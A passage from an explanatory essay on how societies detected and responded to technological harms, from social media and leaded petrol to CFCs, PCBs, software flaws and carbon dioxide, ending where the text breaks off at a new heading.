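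### Social media and adolescents

Fraud is easier to identify than harm to mental health from social media, because a fraud victim usually knows what happened. A depressed fifteen-year-old who spends four hours a day on Instagram may be depressed because of Instagram, or may use it more because she is depressed, or trouble at home may be causing both. Surveys that only correlate Instagram use with depression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

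One of the best causal studies of social media's effect on mental health is by the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. The design is strong, but the students were adults using a website with no recommended videos and no phone app.

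Experiments give similar results. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment by some of the same researchers before the 2020 election found improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect on young women. Evidence on adolescents is less direct. In Spain, Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found that as fast broadband spread, hospitals diagnosed more mental-health problems in teenage girls but not in boys, though broadband brings much else besides social media.

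The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression since about 2012. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most studies find no effect or a small one, and that already troubled adolescents may use social media more. Orben and Przybylski (2019) calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleagues object that this figure combines television with social media and boys with girls. They report correlations of up to about 0.2 for girls and social media.

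They disagree partly about what an experiment can detect. A girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with friends who stay, but if her whole school quit, she and her friends might spend more time together. If Haidt is right, studies of individuals will underestimate the harm, and researchers would need to randomly assign whole schools to measure it. His argument seems plausible and is a reason to run such trials, but it doesn't show what they would find. The existing studies make a small average harm likely and leave open whether social media caused much of the rise in depression.

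### Australia and the American juries

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though many children had several. In March the regulator said that many under-16s were still using the platforms, and it was investigating several of the largest for possible breaches.

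None of this measures mental health. The law also took effect across the whole country on one day, so researchers can't compare states with and without it, as they did for seat-belt and breach-notification laws. They will have to compare Australia with other countries, or children just below the age limit with those just above it, though the law may also have affected the older children's friends.

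In the United States, a 1996 law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the design of the products, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Car safety researchers similarly shifted their attention in the 1950s from careless drivers to the design of cars, including steering columns. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law, in a case about the safety of children on its platforms. Both companies said they would appeal.

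A jury in a civil case decides whether a product probably contributed to one person's injuries, so its verdict is weak evidence of what social media has done to a generation. The verdicts could still change the companies' behaviour, because thousands of similar claims are pending.

### Why some harms got a quick response

Harm is difficult to trace to a feed, and institutions have also had little time to respond to social media. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people have had more than a century to develop standards for transport. The 2026 verdicts may be social media's equivalent of the 1966 hearings on car safety. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to collect evidence early and require transparency. Both would matter for social media because the platforms hold most of the data on what adolescents see.

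How easily a harm can be traced to its cause explains the contrast between transport and social media well, but it does not explain fraud. Investigators can often trace a stolen payment from one account to the next, yet losses keep rising. A technology's age does not explain the response to the Morris worm either, since the internet had no security institutions when the worm struck in 1988 and gained its first within five weeks.

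The response depended more on who suffered the harm and who could stop it. The worm disabled the computers of the programmers who knew how to remove it. Code Red and Slammer hurt Microsoft's business customers, who could threaten to buy other software, and Microsoft could repair every copy of Windows itself. When a company leaks data, by contrast, its customers suffer most of the consequences. In an investment scam, the victim loses the money, while the bank that sent it and the platform that carried the advertisement may lose nothing. Criminals also change their methods when a defence works, which makes these harms harder to fix permanently than a mechanical fault in an aircraft.

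Governments can change who pays for fraud. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund up to £85,000 to most victims whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud, just as fire insurers had one to demand better wiring.

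## Which harms stayed hidden until they were widespread?

Some harms went on for decades before anyone could demonstrate them, whereas people who lose their savings to fraud usually find out within weeks. By then, almost everybody was using the technology that caused the harm. The best-documented case of a hidden harm is leaded petrol, which went on sale 43 years before Congress passed its first laws on vehicle safety. It challenges the premise that a new technology's harms begin small and visible.

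### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 1926

Car engines of the early 1920s "knocked", or rattled, when fuel burned too suddenly, which kept manufacturers from building more powerful and efficient ones. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. The new fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. According to *A 'Gift of God'?*, by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there suggested experiments, but the head of the relevant division objected that these might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about safety, Midgley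 admitted that they had no experimental data but predicted that the average street would have no detectable lead.

General Motors then paid for a study by the federal Bureau of Mines. Under the final contract, the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, could veto publication of the results.

In late October 1924, five men who made tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 of their 44 surviving colleagues fell ill with tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its tests had found little danger to the public.

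In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on leaded gasoline. He told the participants that no federal law let him control its shipment, even if it proved harmful, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor and leading expert on lead, told them that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that rarely caused striking symptoms. A company might control the danger inside a factory, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find an alternative. Charles Kettering, the president of the Ethyl Corporation, had said that morning that iodine stopped engine knock, and that engines could run on alcohol at high compression without knocking.

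Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, came closest to predicting what would happen. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he said that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He also expected the poisoning to harden people's arteries, according to a review of lead poisoning by Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger (2024) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

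The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven scientists. They studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had worked with leaded petrol for about two years. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations were in place. But in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) also acknowledged that they had examined few people for a short time, and that longer use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They urged Congress to pay for continued research, but this never happened, and sales resumed.

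After drivers had burned about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also working for the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect a risky AI system to fail in minor uses before anyone trusts it with important ones. Leaded petrol seemed safe after this kind of trial because two years was too short for the harm to show.

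### How the evidence emerged

For the next forty years, most of the research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's chief medical officer, and others paid by the industry. Kehoe said the question was "whether a certain concentration of lead is dangerous", and that governments should not prohibit the fuel until someone showed that its exhaust was toxic. But Ethyl was paying for the studies that might have shown this, and it stood to lose if they did.

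Scientists also had trouble finding unexposed people to compare with those exposed. At the 1925 conference, Henderson noted that even Kehoe's control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed some from the laboratory. Later the whole population absorbed lead too, and when everyone has lead in their blood, a doctor can easily mistake the usual amount for a harmless one.

In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" that the lead levels doctors called normal were typical but far above natural levels. He had used lead isotopes to estimate the age of the Earth, and had found lead contamination everywhere he worked. Lanphear and colleagues report that Patterson found about 1,000 times as much lead in the bones of people in industrialised countries as in pre-industrial bones.

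In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, published the study that convinced most doctors that lead could harm children who had no symptoms of poisoning. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, so he collected the milk teeth that Massachusetts schoolchildren had shed and measured the lead stored in them. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, and their teachers rated them as more distractible and worse organised. Ten years later, the children with the most lead were about seven times as likely to have dropped out of school as those with the least.

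The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. The phase-out began in 1973. Car makers also wanted unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were about to install to meet new limits on smog. Some of the credit for the phase-out therefore belongs to rules aimed at pollution that people could see.

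Average blood lead among Americans fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 9 in 1980, according to Lanphear and colleagues. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aeroplanes still use leaded fuel.

### Estimating what the lead did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points each on average, or 824 million points in total. For 1976 to 2016, they used blood samples that a federal survey took from 11,616 young children. No national survey had measured children's blood lead before 1976, so they estimated levels for 1940 to 1975 from records of leaded-petrol consumption, assuming the same relationship between the two as in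 1976 to 1993.

They then divided the people born in each year into seven bands by the level of lead in their blood as children. They used an earlier analysis, which pooled studies of children from several countries, to estimate how many IQ points a child in each band would typically lose. They multiplied this loss by the number of people in the band and added up the results. For example, two million people who lost four points each would add eight million points to the total.

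People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 IQ points. A small drop in the average can greatly increase the share of people with very low scores. If scores would otherwise have averaged 100 with the usual standard deviation of 15, and everyone lost 5.9 points, the share below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 5.4%.

The figure of 824 million is less exact than it looks. Most of the years of heaviest exposure were before 1976, so the estimates for those years depend on the assumed link with petrol. The total includes lead from paint and pipes, though petrol was the largest source, and leaves out everyone who died before 2015. The evidence that lead lowers children's test scores is much stronger. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* counts eleven studies that used natural experiments to test this, and concludes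 that the effect is causal.

Parents and teachers missed this because losing a few IQ points makes little visible difference to one child. Children usually show clinical symptoms only at about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, well above the level of the average American child in the late 1970s. Teachers also had no unexposed pupils for comparison. McFarland and colleagues estimate that every American born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, the level that prompted medical follow-up in 2015.

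Estimates of the damage to mental health are more speculative. McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025), in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, used similar methods and attributed 151 million extra mental disorders to lead. They state that this assumes the published links between lead and mental illness are causal. Some of the better evidence comes from *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, which followed 579 New Zealand children for more than thirty years and found more mental illness among those with higher childhood exposure. But an observational study cannot fully rule out that other differences between the children explain the result.

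Henderson's warning about arteries looks right, but researchers disagree widely about the number of deaths. Their estimates cover lead from all sources worldwide, including battery recycling and old paint. *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019* estimates that lead caused 850,000 deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019. The economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimate nearly 5.5 million for the same year. According to WYSO (2023), the lower figure counts only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while the higher one includes other effects such as hardened arteries. A newer study estimates 3.5 million deaths in 2023, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*.

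The Center for Global Development supports the 5.5 million figure with a study of people living near American racetracks, where cars burned leaded fuel. It calculates that a rise of 0.1 micrograms per decilitre in average blood lead was associated with 37 more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 elderly people. At the 5 micrograms typical of poorer countries, the same ratio gives 1,850 extra deaths per 100,000, which would double the usual rate. This is good evidence that lead kills people through heart disease, but poor evidence of how many people it kills, because the estimate extrapolates fifty-fold from a change in blood lead that was itself partly assumed.

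By contrast, *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* reports that blood lead was not associated with total mortality among 34,806 Americans examined between 1999 and 2020. It also argues that one influential estimate was too high because it did not account for the fall in people's blood lead after their first test. However, about 95% of the lead that adults retain is in their bones, so a recent blood test is a weak measure of how much lead they breathed in 1970. The newer estimate of 3.5 million deaths uses bone lead, which did not peak until about 2001.

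### Did nobody know, or did nobody listen?

The harm from leaded petrol was only partly hidden. In 1925 nobody knew that amounts of lead too small to cause symptoms could lower a child's IQ. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence to 1979. But speakers at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol warned that lead accumulates in the body, that cars would spread it through every city, and that most doctors would fail to recognise mild cases of poisoning. Officials could have acted on those warnings without knowing about the effect on IQ.

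Some people who defended leaded petrol in public had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the fuel for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Hayhurst wrote that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to keep all lead out of the human body, but feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

Most public-health officials at the conference took the more defensible position that it was unfair to ban a useful product without clear proof of harm. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, pointed out that nothing in the statistics of large cities justified stopping its sale. He was right, but those statistics could hardly have shown mild, slow poisoning, and ordinary doctors were unlikely to diagnose it.

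A dramatic accident can draw attention to the wrong danger. The New Jersey deaths were an early warning that tetraethyl lead was extremely toxic, but they pointed mainly to a danger for factory workers, which manufacturers could reduce with better ventilation and handling. The committee noted that the accidents "threw no direct light" on the danger of ordinary exhaust.

Much of the later ignorance about the harms of leaded gasoline was avoidable. The government had scientists who wanted to investigate and a committee that told it what to study, but it left the work to the industry. *Ethyl lead gas history* says that fifty years passed before scientific or legal challenges had any influence.

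### PCBs, CFCs and tyre dust

American manufacturers began producing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) commercially in 1929. These oily chemicals insulate well and resist fire, so electrical companies filled transformers and capacitors with them. Workers soon developed severe skin disease, and in 1937 the Harvard scientist Cecil Drinker reported that PCBs and related chemicals damaged rats' livers. As with lead, people treated this as a workplace problem.

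Nobody realised how far PCBs had spread until 1966, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding them in fish, eagles and his own family's hair. He had been looking for the pesticide DDT when he noticed substances he could not identify. The United States banned the manufacture of PCBs in 1979, but manufacturers had already sealed them into equipment that lasts for decades. An international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, later set deadlines for countries to stop using PCBs in equipment by 2025 and to deal safely with the waste by 2028. In 2022 Lisa Melymuk and colleagues estimated that at most 30% of countries were on track for the 2028 deadline, and that more than 10 million tonnes of contaminated material remained.

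Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a better example of real ignorance. Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, also led the work that introduced them as refrigerants around 1930. They were much safer for people in the same room than the gases they replaced, which could poison a household or catch fire. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, still wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

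In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses continued.

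In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual thinning worldwide, but nobody had expected a hole over Antarctica. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had published the measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required only a partial cut in CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all production. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

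Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought the world had escaped worse damage by chance. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, he pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the chemistry. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". That seems fair, since refrigerator makers had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone.

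Researchers are still discovering harms from cars. For years, biologists around Seattle watched coho salmon die after rain, often before they could spawn. Researchers suspected something from the roads, and found that water in which they had soaked tyre particles killed the fish. The water contained about 2,000 chemicals, so they separated the mixture into smaller and smaller parts and tested each on young salmon. In December 2020 they identified the lethal chemical as 6PPD-quinone, which forms when 6PPD, a chemical that stops tyres from cracking, reacts with ozone in the air. Tyre makers had used 6PPD for about half a century, but nobody had listed 6PPD-quinone as a pollutant because nobody knew it existed, and a manufacturer could have missed it even after testing every ingredient in the tyre.

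### Old flaws in software

A flaw in a program may do no harm for decades and then become dangerous on the day someone finds it. Shellshock, disclosed in September 2014, had existed since 1989 in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on many of the world's servers. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, had been present since 2013 in Log4j, a free component that records what other programs do. Both flaws could let an outsider take control of a computer.

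Programmers could repair the code within days in each case, much faster than anyone could remove lead from the world's petrol. Finding all the copies was harder, because Log4j was inside thousands of commercial products and many companies didn't know they were using it. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, although it had seen less serious damage than many experts had feared.

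Anyone could read the source code of both programs, so secrecy does not explain the delay. People assumed that such widely used software must be sound. Wide use shows that a program works in normal conditions, but it gives little evidence of what happens when someone deliberately enters an input its developers never imagined.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, customers rely on it and change has become expensive. In 1923 a handful of plants made leaded petrol, and a ban would have inconvenienced few drivers. By 1970 oil refineries and most car engines depended on it.

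The best reply to the dilemma is that institutions ended leaded petrol and CFCs anyway. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the most pessimistic version of it. New products often cause harm through familiar materials, and innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". He says advocates of control tend to lose early fights, but as a technology grows, its harm becomes harder to dismiss and remedies get cheaper.

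Parson's reply shows that late control is possible, and CFCs suggest that it can be quick. But a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Molina and Rowland had also worked out the danger from basic chemistry eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so scientists had an explanation ready to test. Leaded petrol is less encouraging, because control took half a century to begin even though lead was a well-known poison. This suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

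Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning nothing collapses or passes the point of recovery in the meantime. He also expects more trouble from technologies with diffuse, poorly defined capabilities, or with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to them. Both descriptions fit AI better than they fit a fuel additive.

### How often are warnings false?

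These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that proved right. Henderson wanted companies to prove a substance like tetraethyl lead harmless before selling it. Applied strictly, that rule would have stopped many useful products, since no experiment can rule out every harm that might appear in forty years. Yet it might well have allowed CFCs, which passed the safety tests that people knew how to run.

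*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in a European Environment Agency report, reviews 88 cases that critics alleged were false alarms, meaning that governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question, and in some, nobody had regulated anything.

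Hansen and Tickner's count of 84 out of 88 measures how reliable the critics' examples were, not how often warnings are correct, because they started from lists of alleged false alarms rather than from all the warnings that people had made. They also excluded warnings that governments ignored, which probably include many of the mistaken ones. They did not count unsettled cases as false alarms, though some of those dangers may later prove imaginary. And they judged the cases themselves, in a report that set out to draw lessons from neglected warnings. Estimating how often warnings are false would require following every serious warning from a particular year, such as 1970, to the present.

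False alarms can do damage. The 1976 swine flu vaccine probably gave several hundred people Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the expected epidemic never came. But governments can monitor a possible harm without banning a product or vaccinating a whole country. Monitoring leaded petrol would have cost little, even if the fuel had proved safe. The scientists who cleared it in 1926 asked for continued monitoring, but no national survey measured the lead in American children's blood for another fifty years.

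## Which harms could not be undone?

Governments eventually took lead out of petrol, but they couldn't restore the IQ points people had lost to lead exposure in childhood. Irreversible harm comes in at least three degrees.

All four technologies have caused losses that were final for the victims, even as the society around them carried on. Cars, electricity and aircraft have all killed people. The internet kills far fewer people directly, but the FBI linked at least 20 suicides between October 2021 and March 2023 to criminals who tricked minors into sending sexual images and then blackmailed them.

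Damage to a system that many people share can also last for generations. Examples include the damage to the ozone layer and the contamination of food chains by PCBs that leaked from old transformers.

Irrecoverable harm goes further and destroys a society's ability to respond and recover. Carbon dioxide from vehicles, power stations and aircraft has done the most lasting damage to a shared system, so it is the best test of whether any of these technologies has caused irrecoverable harm.

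### Why the warming stays

The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Power generation produced about 26% of emissions in 2023, and transport produced about 15%, mostly from road vehicles. Aircraft emit roughly 2.5% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Their vapour trails also warm the planet but disappear within hours, while much of their carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

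Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, worked out what would happen if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether. Of every 100 tonnes people emit, about 50 are in the air while emissions are rising, because plants and the ocean absorb the rest. The ocean keeps absorbing it after emissions stop, but after a thousand years about 20 of the 100 tonnes are still in the air. The excess over the natural level therefore falls only to about 40% of its peak.

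Carbon dioxide will average 427.7 parts per million this year, 54% above its pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The excess is about 150 parts per million. If emissions stopped tomorrow and 40% of that excess remained in the year 3000, the concentration would then be close to 340 parts per million, roughly what it was in 1980.

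The Earth would hardly cool as the carbon dioxide declined, because the ocean delays the warming. The deep ocean is still cold and absorbs much of the extra heat, which keeps the surface cooler than it would otherwise be. As the water warms, it absorbs less heat, and this cooling effect fades about as fast as the falling carbon dioxide reduces the heating. In the model that Solomon and colleagues used, temperatures stayed within about half a degree of their peak until the end of the millennium.

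Other effects last as long as the warmth does. Solomon and colleagues estimated that a peak of about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the world will reach in roughly a decade at the present rate, would cut dry-season rainfall in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia by 8–10% for centuries. Rainfall fell by about 10% during the American dust bowl of the 1930s, but that drought lasted only ten to twenty years. The sea would also keep rising, because water expands as it warms and ice sheets melt slowly.

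Climate scientists now call the warming that follows the end of emissions the zero emissions commitment. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, put the best estimate from earlier models near zero. They also ran a more realistic test, in which emissions continued at close to today's rate for a hundred years and then stopped. Over the next fifty years, temperatures rose in some models and fell in others, and the changes were on average about 30% smaller than in the older experiments. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, found a median cooling of 0.19°C after fifty years, with a range from 0.44°C of cooling to 0.04°C of warming. That is a little more hopeful than the 2009 result, but the median cooling would undo only a small part of the warming so far.

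The reassuring estimates may apply only to moderate warming. Preliminary results in *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) show that temperatures hold roughly steady if emissions stop before warming exceeds 2°C, but keep rising in most models if emissions stop later.

Solomon told reporters in 2009 that climate change "is slow, but it is unstoppable", according to Mongabay's *Many global warming impacts may be irreversible in next 1000 years* (2009). A group of climate scientists replied in RealClimate's *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), a title that is closer to the evidence than Solomon's remark. People can't easily reverse the warming they have caused, but they can stop it from growing by ending emissions if the zero emissions commitment (the further warming expected after emissions end)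 is near zero.

### Could anyone take the carbon dioxide back?

Solomon and colleagues explicitly excluded technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In simulations by Sanderson and colleagues, removing all the added carbon also reversed most of the added warming, although the simpler climate models often used for planning seemed to overestimate this effect. Calling the warming irreversible is therefore partly a judgement about how much carbon removal people will be able to afford.

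UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the limit governments agreed in 2015 to try to keep to. In its most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That scenario requires very fast cuts in emissions and the removal of about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. The Global Carbon Project says that new removal methods, such as machines that filter the air, currently remove about two million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that pace, removing 320 billion tonnes would take more than 140,000 years.

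New forests remove far more, nearly two billion tonnes a year. But people release about twice as much by clearing other forests, and a forest that burns returns its carbon to the air. Even if warming fell back to 1.5°C, any coral species that had already died out would stay extinct, and a lost ice sheet would not regrow quickly.

### The warnings

People had early notice that burning coal could warm the Earth. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C, somewhat above most modern estimates. He expected this to take thousands of years at the rate people then burned coal, and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that the warming had already begun, but he too welcomed it.

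Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years his readings showed that it was rising. In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him that the air would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000, enough to cause "marked changes in climate". The actual increase was about 15%. The advisers suggested exploring whether to scatter reflective particles over the ocean, but did not propose burning less fuel.

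The question was still open in 1965, because the advisers were making a prediction and thermometers did not yet show a clear warming trend that anyone could attribute to carbon dioxide. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 3°C, which is still the usual figure. Exxon's own scientists were making accurate forecasts by then, though the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on such models. In 1995 the UN's climate panel concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate.

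In 1992 governments signed the UN climate convention, which aims to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and refers in one article to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions, but the United States never ratified it, and it set no limits for China or India. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country submits a target that it chooses itself, and faces no penalty for missing it. Fossil-fuel emissions are now about 70% higher than in 1992.

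Leaded petrol went uncontrolled partly because nobody looked for the harm. Scientists predicted the harm from carbon dioxide, measured the cause and then measured the effect, but governments did too little. This counts against the premise that institutions respond once a harm is visible. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things from people who do, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit. Most of the people who will live with the result cannot yet vote. Until recently, fossil fuels also had no cheap substitute, whereas CFCs did.

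### What policy and cheaper energy have changed

The response has still slowed the growth of emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing land, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China. Solar and wind have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

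UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections of future warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). When governments signed the agreement, UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100, and it now expects about 2.8°C under current policies. It is hard to say how much of this drop the agreement caused, because solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015. But they got cheaper largely because Germany subsidised buyers and China subsidised manufacturers, so government policy still deserves much of the credit for the lower projections.

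Progress has slowed since then. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' policies, projects 2.7°C of warming in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) and finds that the outlook has barely changed in five years. According to UNEP, 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade and 124 increased them, and the increases were four times as large as the reductions.

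Fossil-fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but this is weak evidence of a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and attributes the fall largely to lower oil use caused by the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia will more than offset the fall, taking total carbon dioxide emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

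### A gas that lasts a thousand years

Sulphur hexafluoride lasts even longer in the air than most carbon dioxide does. Electricity companies use it in switchgear, the equipment that disconnects high-voltage lines. When a switch opens, current can keep jumping across the gap as an electric arc, and the gas smothers the arc in a small space. Unlike the oil in older switches, the gas doesn't burn, and it isn't poisonous. CFCs appealed as refrigerants for similar reasons.

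A tonne of sulphur hexafluoride warms the Earth about 24,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Scientists long put its lifetime in the air at 3,200 years, but newer estimates are nearer 1,000. Even at the lower figure, about 92% of the gas in the air today would still be there in eighty years, and nobody has a practical way to remove it. But the world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year, which adds about 0.4% to the warming effect of its greenhouse gas emissions.

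The European Union is phasing the gas out of new equipment. Since January 2026 it has generally banned companies from installing new switchgear that uses the gas at up to 24 kilovolts, and bans at higher voltages follow in stages until 2032, with exceptions where no suitable alternative exists. Manufacturers can use a vacuum or purified air instead. Old switchgear can stay in service, so, as with PCBs, companies will have to keep the gas from leaking for decades.

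### Stolen fingerprints

In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for a security check. The files listed relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, and included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace within days, fingerprints cannot be replaced.

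The office said that criminals could do little with fingerprints at the time, but admitted that this might change as technology improved. The risk to undercover officers is more immediate, because a foreign government that holds their prints could identify them at a border whatever name they used. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Congress paid for ten years of identity protection for the victims, who will have the same fingerprints for the rest of their lives.

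The people in the files have permanently lost their privacy, but the government can recover from the damage. Agencies can stop relying on fingerprints alone, and in fifty years few of those people will still be working. Stolen genetic data could matter for longer, since a person's DNA also reveals something about any children they have later.

### Cities built for cars

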